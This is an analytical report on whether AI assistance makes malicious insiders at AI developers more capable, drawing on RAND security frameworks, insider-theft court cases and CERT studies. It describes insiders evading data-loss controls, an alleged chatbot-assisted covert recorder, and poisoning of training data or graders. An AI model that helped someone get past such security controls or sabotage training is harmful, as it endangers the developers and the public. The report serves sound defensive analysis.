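# AI assistance and the technical capability of malicious insiders at AI developers

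## What do AI developers' security plans assume about insiders?

An insider is a person with legitimate access to an organisation's systems, premises or information, whether as an employee, a contractor or a member of a vendor's staff. Some insiders do harm through carelessness, but a malicious insider deliberately uses that access to steal, sabotage or misuse the organisation's resources. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency uses a broader definition, quoted in *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025). It includes anyone who "has or had authorized access to or knowledge of" an organisation's resources, so a former engineer who remembers how the systems fit together is still an insider.

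Companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have good reason to worry about malicious insiders. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks insiders among the most significant risks for the theft of models and intellectual property. To plan against them, these companies can use the common vocabulary of attackers and defences in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND. In that vocabulary, an insider has a lot of access but rather little skill. AI models that give expert help to anyone who asks cast doubt on the assumption that insiders have little skill.

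### What an insider could take or damage

A model's weights are the numbers learned in training that make up the model, and they are the obvious target. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense, along with the data collection and research behind it. To run the stolen model, the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and the thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. Whoever holds the copy can also remove the developer's safeguards. The defender's main advantage is the size of the files. A leading model's weights run to terabytes, so copying them is easier to notice than copying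 a document.

RAND counted at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing models from Meta and Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of outright model theft as of December 2025.

Research know-how is another target for theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel to the report on weights, defines "algorithmic insights" as the techniques, methods and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a thief with the necessary computers, data and engineers could use stolen know-how to build the next several.

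Some of these methods can be explained in a few sentences, and no technical control can stop an employee who understands one from leaving with it in memory. Taking them never required much technical skill, so AI help changes little here. In October 2026, researchers called for tighter limits on what employees can access after an alleged attempt to plant a recording device at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026). Source code is an intermediate case, because a complete training system can take tens of thousands of lines, which nobody memorises, so a thief has to move files.

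An insider can also do damage without stealing anything. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes how a rogue employee could poison the data for a training run, or corrupt the training code or the automated graders that judge a model's answers. The harm could compound from one generation of models to the next. The insider may not need to be senior. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites a press account of an intern who allegedly sabotaged model training by altering code.

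Insiders could also misuse models on the company's own systems. Developers run their newest models internally for weeks or months before any release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own, internally for six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. Staff may also work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the filters that make public models refuse dangerous requests. Delaney and colleagues worry about insiders using such models to develop weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. This doesn't require moving any files out of the company, so a control that watches for large outgoing transfers will not catch it.

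### Motive, access, skill and concealment

Researchers on insider threats commonly divide what an offence requires into motive, opportunity and capability. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018), a survey of the field, uses this model to classify warning signs. Delaney and colleagues apply nearly the same model to AI developers, under the names motive, opportunity and means. For the present question, it helps to use four requirements instead. An insider must want to do the harm (motive), be able to reach what they mean to steal or damage (access), know how to carry out the act and get past any technical controls (skill), and avoid discovery for long enough (concealment).

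Delaney and colleagues divide concealment between means, which includes the ability to act covertly, and opportunity, which includes the chance to act undetected. This is reasonable, because going unnoticed depends partly on what the insider knows and partly on how closely the employer watches. Treating concealment as its own category makes it possible to ask which of those two an AI model changes.

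How long an insider must avoid detection depends on the act. Someone stealing weights has to stay undetected only until they have copied the weights and got away, because the developer can't undo the copying. A saboteur has to keep the tampering hidden until the damaged model is in use, perhaps for months.

Employers have tools for three of the four. Vetting and good management address motive, access rules limit what each person can reach, and logging makes concealment harder. Employers have much less control over skill. They can harden their systems so that an attack takes more skill, but they cannot make their staff less capable, and they spend heavily to hire more capable people. The limited protection they have comes from the fact that a gifted machine-learning researcher or a facilities manager usually knows little about breaking into computers.

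Delaney and colleagues regard that kind of protection as temporary. Of the arguments a developer might offer for why its internal models are safe to use, they judge those based on a lack of means "most likely to erode over time", since models keep getting more capable. As a remedy, they ask developers to measure uplift, meaning how much better people do with AI help than without it, by comparing internal models with publicly available ones. But this comparison measures only what the internal model adds, so it can miss growth in the workforce's total capability. A company could truthfully report negligible extra uplift in a year when public models had made every one of its employees a much better hacker.

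### How RAND ranks attackers

RAND built its framework from written sources and interviews with 32 experts, two of whom specialised in insider threats. The framework sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and pairs each with a security level (SL1 to SL5) meant to stop it. Attackers differ in money, expertise, numbers, infrastructure and existing access, but RAND combined these into a single scale so that companies and policymakers could roughly compare threats. The figures below are upper bounds on a single operation.

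| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1 |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Own infrastructure, no access | SL2 |
| OC3, crime syndicates | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access | SL3 |
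| OC3, insiders | No figure | No figure | No figure | Significant access | SL3 |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources | SL4 |
| OC5, their top-priority operations | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built over decades | SL5 |

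OC3 includes two very different kinds of attacker, the outside team of ten professionals and an insider. RAND describes the insider without numbers, as having "significantly less resources and expertise" than the outside team but significant access to sensitive resources. The definition's example is a senior member of the research team, and the list of actors that follows includes disgruntled employees.

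RAND groups the two kinds of attacker together because a robust defence against either takes a comparable level of investment, even though the particular measures overlap only in part. Read as a claim about attackers, the grouping implies that one aggrieved researcher's everyday access is worth about as much as what ten professionals can achieve from outside in several months with up to a million dollars. That makes sense as long as the researcher lacks the professionals' expertise and they lack the researcher's access. An insider with the expertise of all ten would be a greater threat than either, and the definition of OC3 does not cover such a person.

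RAND's ratings don't supply the missing numbers either. Its experts scored how feasible 38 attack methods are for each class of actor, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and each score reflects the most capable actor in the class. For a method that requires hacking skill, that would normally be the syndicate, so the OC3 score is weak evidence of what an employee could do alone. The scores date from 2024, and RAND said that they estimate only feasibility at that time and that some might change substantially.

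### Where insiders enter the security levels

RAND's Security Level 1 (SL1) is meant to stop amateur attackers. SL2 consists mostly of good standard practice applied everywhere, such as enforced multifactor login and keeping weights on a limited number of monitored servers. The threat model for SL2 leaves out insiders, although RAND calls them "one of the biggest risks for a system at this level". RAND's interviewees had come to agree that insiders were a significant danger and that guarding against them deserved significant effort.

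SL3 is the first of RAND's security levels to cover insiders. RAND defines an SL3 system as one that "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". The controls include reducing the number of people with access to the weights and requiring a second person to approve sensitive actions. RAND advises defenders at SL3 to assume that attackers have "unexpected access or capabilities", whether because they are insiders, know of unreported software flaws, or have studied the system longer than its developers have.

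The "or" in that advice fits two separate attackers, an insider with access and a syndicate with capabilities. RAND designed SL3 by adding together the measures needed against each, and it expected the result to help against outsiders who hijack an employee's account or device, thereby combining skill with access. So SL3 doesn't assume that everyone inside is incompetent. But a hijacker lacks much of what a real employee has, such as a reason to be in the building, colleagues who trust them, and a working knowledge of which requests look normal.

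Security plans already treat insiders with expert backing separately. In the 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place the main structural defence against "sophisticated insider threats, including planted operatives" at the fourth level, which corresponds to attacks by state institutions. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic, whose categories of insider differ from RAND's, also excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard as of February 2026. In practice, they have in mind backing from a foreign intelligence service. An AI model could give some of the same technical advice to an employee with no handler. It could not provide the legal cover or tapped communication lines that RAND also lists among a state's resources, so an employee with a chatbot does not become an OC4 operation. Such an employee belongs somewhere between OC3 and OC4, but the scale has no finer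 levels to show where.

Developers have been slow to include insiders in their security plans. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some commit to protecting model weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, providers now specify which threat actors, including insiders, their security measures are meant to stop, according to a 2025 description by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

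Earlier versions of Google's framework recommended RAND's SL2 for models with dangerous potential for misuse, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a staff member of the research group GovAI. RAND had expressly left insiders out of that level. In April 2026, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) replaced SL2 with "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Examples include dedicated insider-risk teams and background checks for staff with sensitive access.

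Google's reasoning still relies partly on attackers' resources. For models that could help with chemical or biological weapons, Google argues that the actors who would gain most have low to medium resources, and so are unlikely to pose a theft threat at RAND's OC3 level. This argument holds for outsiders but not for insiders, because RAND defines an insider as an OC3 attacker with few resources.

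Google considers baseline controls such as background checks and access restrictions sufficient for now against staff who might misuse its models. Background checks address motive and access restrictions address access, so this position includes no explicit assumption about insiders' technical skill, although how well access restrictions hold depends on the skill of the person trying to get around them.

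RAND has not revised the scale since 2024. In a July 2026 report that followed a May 2025 workshop with 20 experts, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced the 2024 definitions of all five attacker classes and all five security levels. They do treat AI as a new hazard inside companies, and warn that a coding assistant with broad access might show staff information they have no clearance to see. But the wording on insiders is unchanged and still balances less expertise against significant access.

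An ordinary employee and an expert attacker hired by the same AI developer can have the same badge and permissions. Under RAND's definitions, they then differ only in expertise, including expertise in going unnoticed. If AI assistance can give the employee that expertise on request, it is unclear what difference remains.

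## How much skill did known thefts from AI and self-driving-car companies take?

Court records suggest that thefts from AI and self-driving-car companies have taken very little technical skill. In most of the known cases, the employee allegedly copied files that his job already let him open. Prosecutors alleged that one of these employees, an engineer at Google, used ordinary office software to get around a technical control. In the most recent case, by contrast, an engineer at OpenAI allegedly built a recorder with help from an AI chatbot and hid it in a room where he had no authority to attend meetings.

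The cases show how much skill each theft took, not how much skill the thief had. Most of the accused were capable engineers who could perhaps have managed something harder. Ordinary use of access means copying files that the job allows a person to open. Simple concealment means steps such as wiping a laptop or faking attendance at the office. Defeating a technical control means getting past something the company built to stop or detect the theft.

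### Copying files they could already open

Anthony Levandowski helped lead Google's self-driving-car project, which later became Waymo. As he prepared to leave, he downloaded thousands of confidential files, including development schedules and product designs, to his own laptop. He then founded Otto, a self-driving startup that Uber bought in 2016 for more than $600 million.

Waymo sued Uber in 2017, saying that a supplier had accidentally copied it on an email with drawings of an Uber circuit board that looked like one of Waymo's own. Waymo also alleged that Levandowski had wiped his work laptop after the download. According to Gizmodo, the companies settled in February 2018, and Google's parent company received $245 million in Uber shares. Uber and Levandowski maintained throughout that Waymo's secrets never reached Uber's servers.

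Judge William Alsup, who presided over the civil trial, took the unusual step of recommending a criminal investigation, according to Arkansas Online. In August 2019, prosecutors charged Levandowski with 33 counts of theft and attempted theft involving 14,000 files. He pleaded guilty to one count and was sentenced to 18 months. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* also lists a $95,000 fine and about $756,000 in restitution. Alsup called it the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen, but Levandowski had simply downloaded files he was authorized to open. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

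Two engineers on Apple's self-driving-car project faced similar charges. Apple had told only about 5,000 of its 135,000 employees about the project, and about 2,700 of those could access its databases, including Xiaolang Zhang, who designed and tested circuit boards. In April 2018 he returned from paternity leave and told his supervisor that he was resigning and moving to China to join an electric-car startup. The supervisor thought he was being evasive and called in Apple's security staff, who found a burst of searches and downloads on his account and camera footage of him leaving the building with a large box. Zhang admitted taking circuit boards and a server and sending files to his wife's laptop. He pleaded guilty in 2022, and a judge later sentenced him to 120 days in prison.

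The other Apple case began when a colleague reported seeing Jizhong Chen taking photographs in the project's workspace in January 2019. According to the FBI, Apple then found more than 2,000 confidential files on Chen's personal hard drive and learned that he had applied for a job at a Chinese competitor. Prosecutors charged him with theft of trade secrets, and he pleaded not guilty.

Apple had already done much of what security frameworks recommend by restricting the project to people who needed access. This reduced the number of people who could steal from it, but it could not stop someone with access from copying what he was allowed to see.

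The AI industry's closest equivalent is a civil suit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, filed in August 2025 against Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers. According to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI alleged that Li sold about $7 million of company shares and quit three days later, taking secrets about its Grok models with him. The company said that when it confronted Li, he admitted the theft in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, and admitted trying to conceal it.

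xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Li broke California's computer-crime law. Courts have applied that law to people who log in with a valid password and then take data without permission, so we can infer little from this claim about Li's methods, including whether he hacked anything.

When the court issued a temporary restraining order against Li, it found that xAI would probably succeed on its trade secret claim, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden. This preliminary finding, made before any trial, is stronger than an allegation but much weaker than a verdict.

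xAI also sued OpenAI, and accused another former engineer and a senior finance executive of wrongdoing along with Li. OpenAI argued in its motion to dismiss that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI acquired, used or even knew about the secrets. It has also said that Li never worked there. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 and again in June, the second time without leave to amend. As Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported, she held that asking a new hire about past work does not amount to encouraging theft. Her ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct and did not decide whether Li took anything.

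### Getting around Google's data-loss controls

Among these cases, Linwei Ding came closest to defeating a technical control. Google hired him in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains and runs large AI models. The job gave him access to confidential information about the data centres' hardware, the software that coordinates it and the AI models it supports, according to *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, the U.S. Department of Justice's March 2024 announcement of the original charges.

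Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that he took more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets. Prosecutors had alleged that he uploaded over 1,200 documents and 14,000 pages in all, according to the magazine The Wire China. The secrets covered Google's custom AI chips, its network hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

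Google had data-loss prevention systems, which are meant to detect confidential files leaving the network. Prosecutors alleged that Ding avoided them by copying the contents of source files into the notes application on his work laptop, then uploading the notes as PDFs. A chatbot could have suggested this, but someone who has had an email attachment blocked could also have thought of it. The systems seem to have relied on the form the information took, and changing that form required no special knowledge. The Justice Department's later account of the trial evidence does not include this allegation, and the jury did not have to accept it to convict Ding of theft.

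His other alleged method of concealment was even cruder. Prosecutors said that in December 2023 he had a colleague scan his badge at the entrance to a Google building to make it look as if he was working in the United States while he was in China.

By then Ding had been secretly involved with Chinese startups for more than a year. He had discussed becoming chief technology officer of one and had founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, and in November 2023 he presented his company at an investor conference in Beijing.

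According to the 2024 indictment, Google first questioned Ding in December 2023, after it detected him uploading more files from China. After he resigned later that month, Google learned of the Beijing presentation, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. Google therefore already had records of the main theft but did not examine them until it learned of the presentation.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of espionage but upheld the theft convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria as finding the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", and the evidence too weak to prove that Ding intentionally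 colluded with the Chinese government. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

A federal judge considered the scheme disorganised, yet it ran for about eleven months inside one of the world's most technically capable companies.

### A hidden recorder at OpenAI

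Abdulrahman Alfozan's case is the only one in which prosecutors allege that AI helped the insider. Alfozan joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has tested the account that follows.

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room, which executives used to discuss unreleased research, product plans and dealings with government. Alfozan, who is accused of planting the device, "had no authority to access or to participate in meetings" in the room, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). If the allegations are true, he sought information that his job did not let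 him reach, unlike Levandowski, Zhang and Ding.

*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes two kinds of AI help that the FBI alleges in court documents. About six weeks before the incident, Alfozan allegedly asked an AI agent OpenAI provides to staff which meeting rooms held six or more people, and where executives and outside partners usually met. Then, between September 24 and 30, someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to work on an audio recorder with live listening, speech-triggered recording and encryption. Investigators connect Alfozan to that account through shared identifiers and internet addresses. The complaint does not charge his wife.

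The internal agent was allegedly used for reconnaissance. A new employee might ask the same questions for innocent reasons, and a colleague or an office directory might have answered them. Asking the agent, however, avoided the risk that a colleague would wonder why.

It is harder to judge how much the chatbot added. The first prompts date from September 24, and OpenAI believes the device was installed around September 28. Four days is quick for building a custom recorder, even on a cheap, widely available circuit board. But Alfozan has degrees from MIT and Berkeley and worked on OpenAI's platform for AI agents (Forlini, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*). An engineer with that background could probably have built a recorder from published instructions, given more time. If the allegations are accurate, the chatbot's clearest benefit was speed.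 The case provides little evidence of what a facilities manager could have done with the same help.

The device's protections had some effect. Nobody could recover or decrypt the files on the forensic copy OpenAI made of the memory card, so it is still unknown whether the device captured a conversation. OpenAI and the Justice Department have described the contents as encrypted, while the FBI wrote in its affidavit only that they may have been.

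OpenAI told Forlini that the recorder was sophisticated and designed to evade detection, but a specialist team found it during a physical sweep of the room about two days after it was installed. Cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded Alfozan near the room on ten days in September. On October 5, a newly installed camera allegedly filmed him looking behind the television. Security staff also searched a bag he had left in a printer room and found a second recording board alongside his wallet and identification.

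In a statement quoted by ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026), OpenAI said that it also used AI in the investigation, and that its models helped it "understand the device and where it had come from", and so identify the employee who had planted it. It did not say how much the models added to what cameras and investigators would have found anyway. The alleged offender's use of the chatbot left a dated record of each step, which prosecutors now present as evidence.

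The FBI arrested Alfozan on October 9. He faces one count of secretly intercepting conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. His trial begins on January 20, 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Judge Chhabria, who presided over Ding's trial, also has this case.

Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with espionage, although they say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. On November 24, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse granted him release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors reply that the defence wrongly assumes their investigation is complete,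 according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays a CNBC report.

### Would AI help have changed these cases?

The table grades the skill that each act required, or would have required if the allegations are true.

| Person and employer | Existing access | How the material left | What exposed it | Legal outcome | Skill needed |
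|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levandowski, Google | Project leader with access to the files | Download to own laptop | Supplier's misdirected email, then forensics | Guilty plea to one count; 18 months; pardon | Ordinary access; alleged simple concealment |
| Zhang, Apple | Project databases and hardware | Transfer to wife's laptop; hardware carried out | Evasive resignation meeting, then logs and cameras | Guilty plea; 120 days | Ordinary access |
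| Chen, Apple | Project files and workspace | Allegedly, own hard drive and photographs | Colleague's report | Charged in 2019; pleaded not guilty | Ordinary access (alleged) |
| Ding, Google | Data-centre hardware and software information | Upload to personal cloud account | Later uploads and a public pitch, then logs | Theft convictions upheld, espionage counts overturned; appealing | Ordinary access; alleged evasion of a weak technical control |
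| Li, xAI | Early engineer at the company | Allegedly took secrets about Grok when leaving | xAI confronted him | Civil suit; restraining order | Simple concealment (alleged) |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | None to the executive meetings | Allegedly, hidden audio recorder | Physical sweep, then cameras and AI analysis | Pleaded not guilty; trial in January 2027 | Physical concealment and some electronics (alleged) |

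The men who copied files would have gained almost nothing from AI help in taking them. Levandowski did not need advice to download a file, nor did Zhang to carry a box out of a building. These people used simple methods because those methods worked. What they did fits RAND's description of an insider with significant access and modest expertise, although Levandowski and Ding had plenty of technical ability.

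Expert advice might have made more difference to concealment. An adviser who understood corporate monitoring could have warned Zhang that a sudden burst of downloads would stand out. But much of what gave these people away happened outside the computer system. A supplier sent an email to the wrong company, a supervisor distrusted an explanation, and a colleague noticed a camera. Ding pitched his startup in public because he needed investors, and a thief who wants to profit from stolen technology usually has to show it to somebody. Court records leave out anyone who avoided these mistakes.

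None of these cases is known to have involved model weights. The secrets in Ding's case concerned the machines and software used to train and run models, and OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. This limits what the cases can show about weight theft, because weights are far bulkier than a few thousand pages of documents and may sit on servers that most staff cannot reach. An employee who wanted them might have to defeat controls that Levandowski and Ding never faced, and a lack of skill could still be an obstacle. Of the six, only Alfozan is accused of trying to get something clearly outside his own access, and he is also the only one accused of turning to an AI model for help.

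## What holds malicious insiders back: skill, access or motive?

The two plausible answers lead to opposite conclusions about AI. The access-and-motive view is that insiders do harm when they have a reason to and can already reach the target. The engineers who copied files from Google and Apple met both conditions and needed no technical help. If most malicious insiders are like those engineers, an AI model gives them help they don't need, and employers should keep concentrating on vetting and permissions.

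The skill view concerns the files those engineers left alone, which were the ones they had no permission to open. At an AI developer, most staff may have no permission to open the model weights. An aggrieved recruiter or office manager who wanted the weights would have to get past technical controls, and probably wouldn't know how. If that lack of skill is what has protected everything beyond each person's own permissions, AI help weakens the protection across the whole company at once.

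Both sides can accept the same record of past cases and still disagree about how many employees wanted to do harm, lacked authorized access, and gave up because they couldn't work out how to get in. Such employees don't appear in the record. If they are rare, AI assistance makes little difference to the risk from insiders.

### Fraud and theft

The largest public collection of insider cases comes from CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT began collecting them with the US Secret Service in the early 2000s, and by 2012 its database held more than 700.

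The first *Insider Threat Study* report (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004) covered 23 incidents involving 26 insiders at banks and other financial firms between 1996 and 2002. The insiders used simple, legitimate commands in 87% of the incidents. Only 9% involved a script or program, and the researchers found no evidence that anyone had scanned the employer's systems for weaknesses beforehand. In one case, two credit union employees whose job included updating credit reports took money to delete bad entries and invent good ones. Half of the 20 insiders for whom the researchers had information didn't know what technical security measures their employer used.

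*Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012), a later CERT study, looked at 80 fraud cases from 2005 onwards, 67 by insiders and 13 by outsiders. It classed 57 of the 80 (71%) as authorised use or a non-technical way around a procedure. Only six of the offenders had technical jobs, and four of those used no technical method.

The same study suggests that how much insiders can take depends more on their position than on their technical ability. Accountants caused average losses of $472,096 over 41 months, compared with $104,430 over 26 months for technical staff. These groups are tiny (six accountants and four technical employees), but the pattern is plausible because accountants could move money and were often the only people checking that others moved it properly.

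Theft of intellectual property is a better guide to AI companies than fraud, because fraud usually means misusing records that the job already lets a person change. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) studied 48 such thefts and found that 79% of the insiders stole within their own area of responsibility. *An Analysis of Technical Observations in Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Hanley, Dean and colleagues, 2011) examined how the material left in 50 cases from the same database, probably including many of the same thefts. The most common routes were ones an ordinary office worker can use: work email (30%), removable media (30%) and remote access to the network (28%).

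Some of these thieves did run into limits on their access. In 21 of the 48 cases, Moore and colleagues identified an "ambitious leader", who planned the theft for a new business or a competitor, often with help from others. In just over half of the 21, the leader was authorized to use only part of the material and had to obtain the rest, mainly by recruiting colleagues. One insider asked her supervisor for a place on a special project, which gave her access to highly sensitive information shortly before she left the country with a company laptop.

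These insiders got past access limits by persuading people, which counts against the skill view. An employee who can't break into a system may find a colleague who can open it. But recruiting is risky, because anyone the insider approaches might refuse and report it. Moore and colleagues observed that the more an organisation divides up access, the more planning and coordination a theft requires. In the 2004 finance study, someone besides the insider knew at least part of the plan in 85% of incidents. An insider who could get past a control with advice from an AI model would need fewer accomplices, so the employer would have fewer chances to hear about the plan.

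### Sabotage

Saboteurs have tended to be more technical. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 incidents between 1996 and 2002 in which the insider's main aim was to damage an organisation or harm a particular person. Of the insiders, 86% held or had held technical jobs, most often as system administrators. In 39% of the cases, they used at least one relatively sophisticated method, such as a program written for the purpose or a tool that probes systems for weaknesses. *The CERT® Guide to Insider Threats* similarly describes the typical saboteur as a technical user with privileged access who wants revenge for something that happened at work.

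System administrators have more access than almost anyone else, and employers had given 57% of the saboteurs administrator access when they hired them. Because the same people had both skill and access, the figures can't show whether a lack of skill or a lack of access keeps other employees from attempting sabotage. Skill wasn't always necessary, since 61% of the saboteurs used only unsophisticated methods.

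The timing of the attacks better supports the skill view. Only 43% of the saboteurs still had authorised access when they attacked, and many had already left the company. In 31% of cases, the employer had disabled the insider's access before the attack. Former staff who got back in had to rely on what they knew or had prepared, such as a colleague's password or a secret account. But some benefited from their employer's carelessness. One employer disabled a dismissed administrator's account but forgot to cut off his remote access or change the main system password, and he made the system unusable for three days.

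In one case from the finance study, an employee who had quit over his bonus left behind a "logic bomb", malicious code that runs at a set time or when a particular event occurs. It deleted 10 billion files on more than 1,300 servers, and repairs cost about $3 million. Today an AI model might help someone with no programming experience write destructive code, but that person would still need a way to put it on the servers.

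DTEX, a security company that sells insider-risk monitoring tools, argues that generative AI shortens the time between a grievance and working malicious code. It considers privileged insiders such as engineers the most dangerous, especially during layoffs. Its warning is mainly that skilled people can act faster, perhaps before they have calmed down or lost their access. DTEX does not show that AI enables unskilled employees to commit sabotage.

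The CERT cases are also a poor match for the sabotage that most worries AI developers. Most of the saboteurs wanted revenge, and employers usually discovered the attack because a system behaved oddly or stopped working. Someone who corrupts a model's training has to know enough about training to make changes colleagues won't notice. That takes more skill than deleting files, so expert help could make a larger difference.

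### What experts think weak attackers can do

Experts can assess attacks that do not appear in any case file. For RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights, experts judged how feasible 44 methods of acquiring these insights would be for each of RAND's five attacker classes.

They considered several methods feasible even for amateurs (OC1), including using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems, tricking staff, obtaining information through former employees, and tampering with outside software that the company uses. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that these methods work mainly because of mistakes by the defender's staff and weaknesses in its procedures. The workshop's participants consistently gave the highest priority to human routes, which include bribery, extortion and coaxing information out of employees. They were particularly concerned about staff accidentally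 revealing secrets in conversation or at conferences.

The experts' ratings mostly support the view that access and motive, more than skill, hold malicious insiders back. If an amateur outsider can obtain valuable research, a lack of hacking skill can't be much of an obstacle to an employee, who starts with far more access. But the ratings concern know-how, which is much easier to carry away than model weights, so the experts might have rated weight theft differently.

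The scores are also less precise than they look. Each expert gave a yes-or-no answer on feasibility, and RAND combined the answers into a five-point scale. A high score therefore means many experts thought a method could work, but it is only weak evidence of how often it would.

Some attacks that the experts thought amateurs would struggle with require more than knowledge. They judged it much harder for OC1 and OC2 attackers to compromise hardware before it reaches the company, because this takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long-term presence. A chatbot can explain such an operation but can't provide any of these.

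### The cases that nobody recorded

An incident usually enters the CERT collections only if someone attempts it, the employer notices, and it reaches the police, a court or the press. Randazzo and colleagues acknowledge that they "can say nothing about cases not known or reported". In the 2012 fraud study, 66 of the 67 insider cases ended in a finding of guilt. But Hanley and colleagues cite a survey in which organisations said they handled 72% of insider incidents internally, without legal action or the police.

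Records of insider cases probably under-represent highly skilled insiders, who are harder to catch, and so may understate how much skill malicious insiders have. AI would add little to what these people can do. The records may also omit clumsy attempts that failed early, because an employer can dismiss the person without taking the case further. AI could matter a great deal in these cases by turning a failed attempt into a successful one.

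Records of insider theft leave out employees who never tried because they didn't know how. If a lack of skill stopped every employee from reaching anything beyond their own permissions, all recorded thefts would involve ordinary access, and researchers would find that insiders need almost no skill. They would find the same thing if access and motive, rather than skill, held insiders back, so the finding can't show which explanation is right.

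Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their data include only people who were caught and prosecuted, so they can't say how many others decided against stealing for fear of being caught. They also can't say how many decided against it because they lacked the skill. To count these people, researchers would need to find employees who wanted to steal but didn't, and few would admit it.

The age of the cases adds to the uncertainty. Most happened before 2012, often at companies with weak controls, where an employee could do serious harm using only their ordinary access. The more tightly an AI developer restricts access to its weights, the fewer of its staff can do serious harm this way.

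### A worked example

A simple calculation shows why the missing cases matter. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose an AI developer has 2,000 staff, of whom 100 can reach the model weights as part of their job. One employee in 1,000 is malicious, and 5% of staff without access could get past the controls unaided. On average, the company then has 0.1 malicious employees with access and 1.9 without. Of the 1.9, 5%, or 0.095, could get past the controls. The expected number of malicious employees able to take the weights is therefore 0.195.

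Now suppose AI help raises the 5% to 50%. The number with access stays at 0.1, but the number without access who could succeed rises to 0.95, for a total of 1.05. The table compares this company with one where 1,000 of the 2,000 staff already have access.

| Expected number of malicious employees | 100 staff have access | 1,000 staff have access |
|---|---|---|
| With access | 0.1 | 1 |
| Without access | 1.9 | 1 |
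| Able to take the weights, no AI help (5%) | 0.195 | 1.05 |
| Able to take the weights, with AI help (50%) | 1.05 | 1.5 |
| Increase due to AI | 5.4 times | 1.4 times |

The expected number of capable malicious insiders is *m* × [*A* + *s* × (*N* − *A*)], where *N* is the number of staff, *A* is the number with access, *m* is the malicious share, and *s* is the share of people without access who could get past the controls. The value of *s* hardly matters when almost everyone has access, but when almost nobody does, a tenfold increase in *s* produces almost a tenfold increase in capable malicious insiders. The proportional effect of AI is therefore largest where the company has restricted access most.

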